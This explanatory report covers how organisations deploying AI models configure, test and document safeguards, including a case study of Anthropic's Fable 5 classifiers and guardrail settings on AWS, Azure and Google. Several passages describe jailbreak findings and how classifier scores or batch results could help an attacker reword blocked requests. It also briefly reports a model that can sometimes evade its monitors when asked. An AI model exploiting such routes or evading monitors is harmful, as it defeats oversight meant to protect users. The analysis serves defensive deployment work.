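# Safety controls that organisations deploying AI can configure, test and document themselves

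## Who controls which safeguards in a deployed AI system

Most organisations that offer an AI service did not make the model it uses. A bank or an airline, for example, pays for access to a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that generates text in response to text, and builds its own service around it. The model's developer and the organisation running the service therefore each control some of the safeguards, which are measures that prevent or limit harmful behaviour by the AI system. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests and checks traffic for misuse. The organisation running the service writes the model's instructions, adds its own checks and decides which data the model can access and which actions it can take.

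The model developer trains the model, and a cloud host may run it and sell access to it. "Vendor" here means either company, because a customer's position is much the same with both. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use, and the end user is the person who types the question. The regulator oversees the deployer's industry and, in some places, the vendor as well. OpenAI calls the deployer a "developer", while Anthropic calls it an "operator".

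An imaginary mid-sized bank puts an assistant on its website to answer questions about accounts. The assistant must not give investment advice or reveal another customer's data, and it can refund fees of up to $50. The bank built everything except the model, which it reaches through a vendor's API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's.

### Why the deployer answers for what it only partly controls

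A customer who gets a false answer from the assistant has a contract with the bank and probably does not know the vendor's name. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a false answer from the chatbot on its website. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, just after his grandmother died. It answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, which contradicted the policy on the airline's own web page. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay $812.02.

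The Air Canada case does not show how a court would divide the blame between a vendor and a deployer. Rivers did not discuss who had made the chatbot, and Air Canada gave him no information about what kind of system it was. Bonk (2026), in *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*, reports a similar ruling, but that case does not show this either, because Google both builds and runs AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

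Contracts fill part of that gap, mostly to the deployer's disadvantage. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for judging whether the model's outputs suit their use, including where a human should review them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, likewise states that deployers who accept the company's usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.

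The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), published by the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides responsibility more evenly and calls for exactly one accountable party for each component. In its worked example, an attacker uses prompt injection, text written to override a model's instructions, to make a customer chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. The model developer is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud host is accountable for keeping its customers' processes apart. The application developer is accountable for the filters and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The deploying organisation is accountable for classifying the data, deciding which of it the chatbot could reach, and responding to the incident.

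A bank that built its own assistant fills the last two roles. The division of roles determines who must fix what, but CoSAI leaves liability to law and contract. A customer whose data leaked will still turn to the bank.

### The path of one request

Most of the checks in a deployed AI system are filters, programs that examine what goes into or comes out of a model and allow, block or alter it. Most filters contain a classifier, a model that assigns text to a category such as allowed or forbidden, usually by giving it a score. The threshold is the score at which the filter acts. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, for instance, describes filters that block content at or above the threshold. A false positive is a legitimate request or answer that a filter blocks, and a miss is a forbidden one that it lets through. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false positives.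 Fallback means handing a blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes this for requests that the company's classifiers decline.

Suppose one of the bank's customers writes, "Why did you charge me $35 on Tuesday? Please refund it. And should I move my savings into your bond fund?" The table covers each part of this message in order.

| Step | Who sets it | Who can see it | Who can change it |
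|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| System prompt | The bank, within the vendor's rules | The bank and the vendor; usually not the customer | The bank |
| Vendor's classifiers | The vendor | The vendor; the bank sees at most that a block occurred and a broad reason | The vendor |
| Trained refusals | The model developer, through training | Everyone sees the behaviour; published guidelines give the intention | The developer; the bank can shift some defaults through the system prompt |
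| Tool calls | The bank | The bank; the vendor sees the calls the model writes and the results it receives | The bank |
| Output filter | The bank | The bank | The bank |
| Human review | The bank | The bank's staff, and the customer after a handover | The bank |
| Log | The bank and the vendor, each for its own | Each sees its own; a regulator may ask for the bank's | Each for its own |

The bank's input filter comes first, and it can have more than two outcomes. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a classifier named Jev, compared a plain filter, which blocked every input with a harmfulness score of 0.50 or more, with a tiered one. The tiered filter blocks high-scoring inputs immediately and passes low-scoring ones. For scores in between, it lets the model answer and then has Jev check the answer. With the boundaries at 0.30 and 0.90, 79 of the 774 answers in the test would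 have needed that extra check. The savings question is a natural candidate for the middle group, since a customer may have a good reason to ask what a bond fund is.

The bank's software then joins the message to the system prompt, the standing text that gives the model its role and limits. Askell and Carlsmith compare the deployer to a business owner who takes on a worker from a staffing agency whose rules of conduct come first. The owner can narrow the work without giving reasons, for example by telling the worker not to discuss investments, but cannot order the worker to break the agency's rules. The system prompt is only a written instruction, and a model learns to follow it through training.

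The vendor runs the combined text through classifiers that the bank did not write and cannot inspect. These classifiers may cover far more than the customer's message. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on its Fable models extend to files, search results and stored memory, so text the customer never typed can cause a block.

These classifiers also serve purposes largely unrelated to the bank's rules. Even where a vendor lets customers adjust its filters, the categories are general. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and a recommendation to buy a bond fund falls under none of them. CoSAI's framework makes the model developer accountable for "content filtering and moderation", but a bank that relied on that entry alone would leave no one responsible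 for its rule on investment advice. The framework's separate entry for application safety systems, which it assigns to the application developer, fits that rule much better.

If the classifiers let the request through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither deployers nor users can override, from defaults, which they can. OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match this intended behaviour.

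A model's own refusals are easy to overlook. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a classifier's refusal arrives with a code and a failed input check with an error, but the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. Deployers who log only codes and errors will record the model's own refusals as successful answers.

Trained refusals and filters do not stop the same requests. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the model answered 774 of 970 test prompts with no filter in front of it, and the filter, Jev, had scored 481 of those 774 at 0.90 or more. A deployer therefore cannot infer from how one safeguard handles a request how the other would, and adding a filter can greatly change which requests the service answers. The count does not show whether the model or the filter was wrong about any particular prompt.

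To explain the $35 charge, the assistant needs the account record. The model produces a tool call, a structured request that the bank's software carries out or rejects. That software can limit the lookup to the logged-in customer's account and reject any refund above $50, regardless of what the model has written. The software then returns the result to the model, which writes its answer.

The output filter checks that answer before the customer sees it, but the bank needs to give the filter the customer's question too. In the Jev test, the output check received only the model's answer. "Yes, that would be a sensible step" is harmless on its own, but it is investment advice when it answers the question about the bond fund.

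A $35 refund is within the limit for the bank's assistant, but a request for $80 would go to a member of staff. CoSAI makes the application developer responsible for building the means for a human to step in, and the organisation responsible for deciding when staff should use it and for training them. For systems that can act, CoSAI's list of log entries includes tool calls with their parameters, human interventions and attempts to cross a set boundary. The bank can record all of these itself because they occur in its own software, but it can record what happened inside the vendor's classifiers only as far as the vendor reports it.

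The table would be different if the bank had bought a different kind of product. Microsoft's guidance for cloud customers states that whoever performs a task is usually responsible for its security, although a provider may offer some of its controls as settings. Under CoSAI's scheme, a bank that bought a finished chatbot would leave the system prompt to the product's developer, while a bank that ran an open model on rented servers would have to supply all the filters and monitoring itself. Running the model itself would give the bank the most control but also require the most work and expertise.

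### Configurable, testable and evidenced

The table covers control over a safeguard's settings, which people easily confuse with being able to test the safeguard or having proof that it works. A safeguard is configurable if the deployer chooses its rules or settings, testable if the deployer can find out whether it works by running its own trials, and evidenced if there is a record that an outsider could examine. A safeguard can have any one of these properties without the others.

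An organisation may be able to configure where a cloud host keeps customer data without being able to test or document the result. CoSAI expects platform providers to let customers lock data to a region, and a bank can select its own country in a menu. But the bank cannot observe from its end of the connection where the data went, and it has no proof unless the host supplies an independent attestation.

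An organisation may be able to test a personal data filter that it cannot configure. Google blocks answers that risk exposing sensitive personal data, such as financial account numbers, and customers cannot adjust that filter. If the bank's model came from Google, the bank could still open a trial account, ask the assistant for that account's number in a hundred different wordings and count the blocked answers. The test would be useful because customers can legitimately ask for their own account numbers, so each block would be a false positive. The bank would need to keep the results to be able to show them to anyone else.

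The cloud host builds the separation between the bank's traffic and that of its other customers. The bank cannot configure this separation or reasonably test it by attacking it, so it can only gather evidence that the separation works. It can obtain the host's audit report and look for gaps that affect its own use, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) recommend. The bank then relies on the auditor's work for its confidence in the separation.

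The bank can configure the $50 refund limit, test it by trying to break it and document the results, but documentation takes separate effort. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, the contract under which it carries passengers, but did not file the relevant part. Rivers held that asserting a contract's terms without providing the contract was not enough, and the defence failed. A bank whose engineers tested the refund limit but saved no results would have the same difficulty in a dispute over an $80 refund, even if the limit had worked in the test.

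## What vendors control and what customers cannot see

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is an unusually well documented case of a vendor running classifiers that customers cannot adjust or inspect. In the first two months after release, Anthropic changed the model's safeguards three times and withdrew the model once.

Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 lacks some of them, and only vetted organisations can use it. Outsiders can therefore compare the model with and without some of its vendor's safeguards, which is rarely possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch, contains some of the results.

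### How the classifiers decide

Fable 5's cybersecurity check has two stages. A small program called a probe screens all traffic by reading the values the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe finds something suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines the conversation, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges, including variants that imitate jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards). Anthropic also gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses tools, because those make widespread abuse possible.

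The classifiers scan files, search results, stored memory and anything that arrives through connectors, which are Anthropic's links between a model and outside services. If one of the bank's customers pastes in a suspicious email containing code and asks whether it is a scam, the code could set off a check for malware. Because the flagged text stays in the conversation, a user who switches back to Fable 5 after a block may be blocked again for the same reason.

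Safeguards can also block a task late. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models can attack software, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. A customer running a long job may see the model stop or change partway through.

Many false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The reasoning is that most jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so if it lies well inside harmless territory, the attacker gains access to something harmless. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. When a customer reports a wrongly blocked request, the classifiers may therefore be working as intended.

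After a block, the vendor can refuse to answer or fall back to another model. Anthropic chose fallback for its own apps because an answer from its next most capable model, at that time Claude Opus 4.8, is better for users than no answer. API customers get a refusal with a category unless they set up a fallback themselves. A fallback would keep the bank's conversations going, but the bank tested its system prompt on Fable 5, and another model may follow the same instructions differently. Opus also has its own classifiers, which can block the second attempt. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback.

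### Fable 5 from June to August 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June with visible classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. They triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also began requiring business customers to let it keep all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic through a cloud host, so that it could investigate attacks and find false positives. A bank whose rules forbid such storage would have to use a different model.

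Another safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier AI, such as building the systems that train the largest models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card's original wording that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Anthropic would make Fable 5's help less effective rather than fall back to another model. It could do this, for example, by altering the prompt, pushing the model's internal values in a chosen direction or making small changes to the model through extra training. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the 319-page system card, but a customer could not know whether it had affected a particular answer.

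Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The effect on those organisations may have been substantial. If they sent 0.1% of all traffic, the safeguard would have weakened the answers to about three in ten of their requests. They may well have sent more, which would lower the proportion, but the published figures are not enough to calculate it.

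Researchers objected immediately. The AI policy writer Dean W. Ball called the practice "shockingly hostile" and warned that it could silently damage many kinds of work, including his own. On 11 June Anthropic announced that requests flagged under this safeguard would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong trade-off", the company wrote in an apology quoted by WinBuzzer. The revised system card records the change and describes the new behaviour. It discusses the old version of the safeguard mainly in a chapter on the model's welfare, which says early prototypes caused "repeated reasoning failures". The version Anthropic launched may have been less disruptive, but a customer who saw such a failure would have blamed the model rather than the safeguard.

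The next day the US Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls barred access for people outside the United States and for foreign nationals inside it. Fortune (2026) reported that this included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. The seriousness of this is disputed. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could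 produce the same demonstration. CyberScoop reported that some outside experts sided with Anthropic. One of them, Katie Moussouris, had received a copy of the research from Anthropic. Anthropic's comparison is the stronger evidence because it is specific enough for others to repeat, but a customer without a copy of the research could not have repeated it.

Anthropic argues that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily an attacker could use it and how easily others could find it. These scores would also help customers judge whether they are likely to lose their service when a new jailbreak is reported.

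The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic reported that the classifier blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often. The cloud hosts got the model back later than Anthropic's own services did, so a bank that relied on Fable 5 alone would have lost its assistant for at least 18 full days. Managing vendor changes includes planning for such a withdrawal.

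The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Department of Commerce, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Tom's Hardware reported that the review came before the controls ended. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That verdict carries some weight because the department had imposed the controls. But Anthropic's post does not give the number of attempts or an error rate, so a deployer can cite the verdict but do little else with it. Anthropic has promised the government, but not ordinary customers, early access to future models and their safeguards for independent testing.

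The last of the three changes made the safeguards less strict. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. On 6 August it introduced a retrained classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from blocked content, and had added detailed exemptions for harmless uses. Users could expect far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms or lab results, while drug design and virology stayed blocked.

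The update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first, and Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI and other cloud services were "to follow". Two health insurers could therefore have sent the same question about a lab result to the same model on the same day and received answers from different models. Anthropic's help page still had the words "to follow" after it began covering Fable 5.2, the successor that PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported on in November. An insurer using Amazon Bedrock could not tell from the page whether Bedrock was months behind or the page was out of date.

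### What the published figures leave out

Anthropic has published a good deal about attacks that its safeguards fail to stop. In a public competition on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, about 100,000 attempts produced only two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one, meaning one that unlocks most or all forbidden tasks. An automated attacker completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. But the system card also reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak that worked for single questions within a few hours, and extended it to some tasks with several steps in about two more days.

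These figures matter most to governments and to anyone worried about cyberattacks. A bank whose assistant answers account questions has more reason to worry about false positives, and Anthropic has published much less about those.

The figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all of Anthropic's customers, and the system card's own results show that it is a poor guide to any one of them. On Terminal-Bench, a set of ordinary programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials hit a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, between Mythos 5 at 88.0% and Opus 4.8 at 82.7%, so the classifiers removed more than two thirds of the lead it would otherwise have had over the older model. On SWE-bench Pro, another programming test, Fable 5 scored 80% and Mythos 5 80.3%, a difference too small to matter. A software company's work could resemble either test. All of these measurements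 predate the July classifier, which flags harmless coding requests more often.

Refusal rates also vary with how the model is deployed. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on requests that touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer. The model refused 0.01% of them through the API without a system prompt, and 0.49% on the Claude website, which has one. Both rates are low, but the second is almost fifty times the first. The bank will use its own system prompt, so its rate cannot be predicted from either number. Anthropic warns that classifier settings differ between its products and change on a different schedule from the models. It describes its results as a snapshot of early June.

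Anthropic evidently has more detailed figures. According to its help page, customers pay for requests that the classifiers refuse before the model has written anything if those requests fall under biology, distillation or frontier AI development. The page describes these as the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic must have measured or estimated those rates to rank the categories, but the page does not give them. Customers therefore pay when harmless requests are refused in these categories, without knowing how often that happens.

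The bank would need to know what share of conversations like its own the classifiers would stop, how many of those were legitimate, and how both numbers changed with each update. The API reports blocks, so the bank can count them in its own traffic once the service is running, but it cannot forecast them before launch. It also cannot learn whether a particular request fell within the safety margin or looked clearly harmful, and therefore whether rewording it is worth trying.

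### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI describes a similar arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. It combines trained refusals, classifiers that run alongside the model and later analysis of stored traffic. Since GPT-5.6, it has also used classifiers that read the model's internal values. Before the launch, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Customers cannot estimate from such a warning how many false positives to expect.

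OpenAI also monitors every use of Astra in which the model calls tools, looking for misbehaviour by the model itself. The bank's assistant calls a tool whenever it looks up a fee, so if the bank used Astra, this monitoring would cover much of the bank's traffic. OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the monitors when asked to.

Both companies relax their rules for customers they have vetted. Anthropic has restricted the release of Mythos 5 and has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI blocks general users of Astra from creating exploits and plans to open more complex work to trusted users through a programme called Daybreak. In November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users. Vendors do not always make these decisions alone, and *US lifts restrictions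 on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

Google's documentation is most useful on the filters that customers can set themselves, but Google discloses less about the model behind them. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, among six companies that earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size, components and architecture.

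The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators, each measuring whether a company has disclosed a certain kind of information. The indicators cover the data and computing power used to build a model, the model and its release, and what happens after release, including usage data, the measurement of effects and ways to hold the company to account. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that the average had fallen from 58 to 40 points in a year. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the indicators, several of which became harder to satisfy, but part of it is real, because some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

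For a deployer, the findings on evaluations matter more than the total scores. Wan and colleagues found that companies tend to publish many test results, but often with too little detail about the method for outsiders to repeat the tests. Companies that sell mainly to businesses scored far higher than the rest, and IBM reached 95. A bank choosing a vendor should not give these scores too much weight. The gap between the two groups was widest for disclosure about training data and other inputs, which would not tell the bank how often a classifier will interrupt its customers. The index also gives credit for disclosure whether or not the safeguards work.

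### The argument over secrecy

Vendors have two reasons for limiting customers' access to their classifiers. The first is that visible safeguards are easier to work around, as Anthropic warned when it made its hidden safeguard visible. An attacker who sees a block knows to reword the request, while one who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the cause is a safeguard or a weak model. Anthropic's tests reflect this concern. The company had less confidence in its public competition because participants could not rewind a conversation after a block, whereas its automated attacker could and real attackers might.

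The second reason is the scale of the possible harm. Vaccine research can require growing the pathogen the vaccine targets, and a capable attacker will make a weapons project look like such research. If customers could switch the classifier off, so could an attacker with a customer's account. Anthropic accepts many false positives to avoid one miss, because a single miss could be catastrophic and a false positive usually leads to a worse answer or a delay.

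Customers reply that a hidden safeguard deceives honest users along with attackers. The bank's engineers would record a deliberately weakened answer as the model's mistake and might spend weeks rewriting a system prompt that was never at fault. A researcher comparing two models would publish a wrong result. The vendor's motives are also harder to check when the safeguard is hidden. Anthropic justified its safeguard by citing the danger of speeding up AI development, but it also hindered Anthropic's competitors. Ball thought it might interest antitrust enforcers, and the AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that it restricted Anthropic's own research less than anyone else's.

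Customers have the stronger argument about hidden changes to answers. The danger of catastrophic misuse supports a rule that customers cannot switch off, but a vendor can enforce such a rule openly. Anthropic did this for biology and cybersecurity, where it saw the gravest risks, by using visible fallbacks from the first day. It hid only the safeguard on AI development, and it acknowledges in the system card that it is uncertain how severe that risk is. The severity of the harm therefore cannot have made secrecy necessary.

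The vendors have a stronger case for uniform rules, particularly for a service like the bank's. Vetting works for a laboratory whose staff the vendor can identify, but the bank's assistant answers anyone with an account, and the vendor would learn nothing about those users by vetting the bank.

### Which details a vendor could disclose

A vendor can safely disclose a detail if an attacker could not use it to find wording that gets past the safety controls. The table applies that test to the details a deployer would most want.

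| Detail | Value to the deployer | Value to an attacker | Safe to disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a safeguard acted on a request, and in which category | Distinguishes a block from a model error | Some: shows when to reword | Yes; Anthropic already does so |
| False positive rates by category and type of traffic | Allows a forecast before launch | Almost none | Yes |
| Date of each classifier update on each host | Explains sudden changes in behaviour | Some: may point to a host with an older, weaker classifier | Yes, but sometimes only after every host has the update |
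| The full rules, with their exceptions | Helps predict blocks | High: shows which disguise to use | In outline only |
| The score of each request, and the threshold | Shows how close a harmless request came to passing | High: measures the effect of every rewording | No |

False positive rates are the clearest example of information that vendors cannot justify withholding on security grounds. An attacker who learned that a vendor's classifiers wrongly stop 2% of conversations about bank fees would still not know how to word a forbidden request. Vendors may have commercial reasons to withhold these rates, since high rates would put customers off.

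Publishing update dates requires more care, because an update can make a classifier stricter or looser. The August update loosened the biology classifier, so a host that was late to apply it was only more restrictive, and announcing the delay did not help attackers. The July update closed a known gap, so if a host had been late to apply that one, attackers could have learned from an announcement where the gap was still open.

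A plain block shows an attacker only that the last wording failed. A score would also show whether that wording came closer to passing than the one before, so an automated attacker could keep changing the wording to lower the score until it reached the threshold.

A vendor could give a deployer most of what it needs without revealing scores or rules. A bank, for example, could submit several thousand past conversations, stripped of personal data. The vendor could run its current classifiers on them and return only the number of blocks in each category. The bank's staff could then read a sample of conversations from the busiest topics and estimate how many of the blocks were mistakes. The vendor would have to require large batches and limit how often customers submit them. Otherwise an attacker could submit the same batch twice with one sentence changed and compare the totals to learn whether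 the new wording had passed.

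## Content filters that a deploying organisation can configure

A deployer that cannot change its vendor's classifiers can still add its own filters before and after the model. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025), written with ten banks including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, divides these filters into three kinds. Rules-based filters search for specific phrases and respond the same way every time. Model-based filters mostly give the text a score. Agentic filters pass the text to a second AI model, which checks it against criteria the bank sets. Cloud hosts sell all three as "guardrails", often in one product.

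The handbook describes filtering as one of the less complex safeguards to implement. A bank can switch on a filter in an afternoon, but finding out what the filter blocks takes much longer.

### Fixed categories with adjustable thresholds

Most filters that come with a cloud service use categories that the host defines. A classifier assigns the text a level for each category, and the customer chooses the level at which the filter acts. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS service, has six categories and grades text in each as none, low, medium or high, so a single sentence can be high for hate and low for insults.

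The levels measure different things on different platforms. In AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, they express confidence, meaning how likely the text is to be harmful, and Google's Model Armor uses them the same way. Microsoft's Azure grades severity, meaning how bad the content is, in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a customer writes "I could strangle whoever designed this app", the language is clearly violent but not very severe. A filter that grades confidence might block the message at any setting, while one that grades severity would probably allow it at the default setting.

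A "high" filter setting means different things on different hosts. In Bedrock, high strength is the strictest setting and blocks everything the classifier finds harmful, even with low confidence. In Model Armor, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, a high threshold means that the filter acts only when its confidence is high, which makes it the most lenient level. Azure's "high" is also lenient, since it blocks only the most severe content. A bank that copied a "high" setting from Bedrock to Model Armor would therefore get the most lenient level instead of the strictest.

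Organisations can also choose what happens when the filter detects something. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes an option to report detections without blocking them, which can be set separately for prompts and responses. A bank could run a new filter this way for a month and review what it would have blocked before letting it affect customers.

According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, every Azure customer can set the thresholds for the four harm categories to low, medium or high, with medium as the default. Turning these filters off, or setting them to report content without blocking it, requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not currently accepting new ones. However, any customer can turn off the filter that detects jailbreaks. Customers can also turn off the filters for copyrighted text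 and code, but in some cases they then lose the protection of Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment.

Google restricts fewer settings in Model Armor, but it does not let customers turn off the filter for child sexual abuse material. In Bedrock Guardrails, the lowest filter strength, "none", applies no content filter. Bedrock Guardrails does not check the model's reasoning, so a deployer that shows customers the reasoning would need another filter for it.

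Azure leaves some filters off unless the customer turns them on. These include the filter for personal data in the model's answers, which is still a preview feature, and the filter for instructions hidden in documents, which is no longer in preview. If the bank accepted Azure's defaults, Azure would check the assistant's answers for violence but not for other customers' phone numbers.

The bank also has to decide who may change the settings. Google Cloud's *Protect AI applications with Model Armor* describes a "floor", a baseline that security administrators can set for the organisation's filters. Azure instead lets software that calls the model name a different filter configuration in each request, which overrides the one attached to the deployment. A programmer at the bank could therefore loosen the filter for some requests without changing anything on the settings page that an auditor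 would look at. The bank can guard against this by logging the configuration named in every request.

If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and returns the same success code as any other. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* tells developers to check the response for an error message. The bank can make its own software withhold any answer that carries this message, but then the assistant will give no answers whenever the filter fails. When an answer is streamed piece by piece, Azure stops at the first piece its filter rejects, but the customer has already read the earlier pieces.

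Software between the bank and the filter can also fail. Kong sells a gateway, a program through which a company routes its requests to AI models. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* reports that before version 3.14 the gateway silently ignored any Model Armor result of a type it did not recognise, so it could pass on messages flagged by a filter Google had newly added. The gateway now blocks such messages. By default it sends only the customer's latest message for checking. Kong recommends this for accuracy, but the filter can then miss the risk in a message such as "And should I do it?", which depends on the message before it.

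### Word lists and patterns

A filter can apply exact rules without a classifier. The deployer writes a list of words or a pattern, such as ten digits in a row, and the filter checks whether the text contains a match. Azure lets customers apply several lists to prompts, answers or both, and supplies a ready-made list for profanity. When a rule matches, a filter can block the whole text or mask the part that matched.

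Such a rule always gives the same text the same result, so the bank can predict what it will do and show an outsider why it did it. But the rule matches only characters, so it can't account for meaning. If the bank puts "bond fund" on its list to prevent investment advice, the filter would block a customer who asks what fees she pays on the bond fund she already owns, but pass a recommendation to "put it all in fixed income".

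Exact rules work best for things that have a fixed form, such as account numbers. Even then, a crude pattern like "ten digits in a row" would also catch many phone numbers and would miss an account number with spaces in it. The bank can do better because it knows which accounts belong to the logged-in customer. Its filter can strip the spaces from the answer, look up every ten-digit number in the bank's records and mask those that belong to somebody else. A customer can then still get her own account number, which a general filter for personal data might block.

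Content that a filter blocks can still be exposed in logs. AWS warns that blocked content appears as plain text in Bedrock's invocation logs if invocation logging is enabled. A bank could keep an account number off the customer's screen and still record it in a log that dozens of engineers can read.

### Classifiers that read the deployer's policy

Whether a text breaks the ban on investment advice depends on its meaning, and no cloud host has a ready-made category for such advice. The bank needs a classifier that takes the text and a policy the bank has written, and returns a verdict on whether the text violates the policy. Some classifiers of this kind also list the violated rules and give an explanation. The bank can change the filter's behaviour by editing the policy, without retraining a model.

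Bedrock offers a small version of this called denied topics. The customer describes a topic in up to 200 characters and can add up to five sample phrases. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* uses investment advice as its example, defining it as "inquiries, guidance, or recommendations" about managing money to earn returns. That definition would suit a shop, but at a bank it also covers a customer asking which savings account pays more interest. Because the definition includes inquiries, the filter could block the question before the assistant could politely decline it.

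OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard accepts much longer policies. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it, and it comes in 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions. It writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such models follow a policy. It contains 1,000 conversations in ten areas, including privacy, fraud and specialised advice, and pairs each conversation with three policies of increasing difficulty. The policies contain 61,699 distinct rules. The filter has to name every rule that the conversation violates, usually five to seven, and no others.

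At the first level, each rule applies independently. One forbids the chatbot from giving guidance on using a named person's social media posts unless it adds that this is not legal advice. Other rules concern the same topic but do not apply, to test whether the filter reacts to keywords. At the second level, rules change one another. For example, if the user is under deadline pressure, an exception lifts the first rule, but the chatbot must tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer agrees. At the third level, the policy has a similar structure but uses invented concepts defined in its text, so a model cannot rely on what it learned in training.

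The test covered ten frontier models and five smaller models made for filtering. Three of those five cannot output a list of rules, so they were tested on one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already picked out. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model named exactly the right set of rules.

| Model and method | Single rules | Dependent rules | New concepts |
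|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whole policy | 36.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, one rule at a time | 37.5 | 28.4 | 5.2 |
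| FlexGuard, one rule at a time | 26.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| DynaGuard, one rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| ShieldLM, one rule at a time | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The other eight frontier models scored between 39% and 54% on single rules. All these models predate Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

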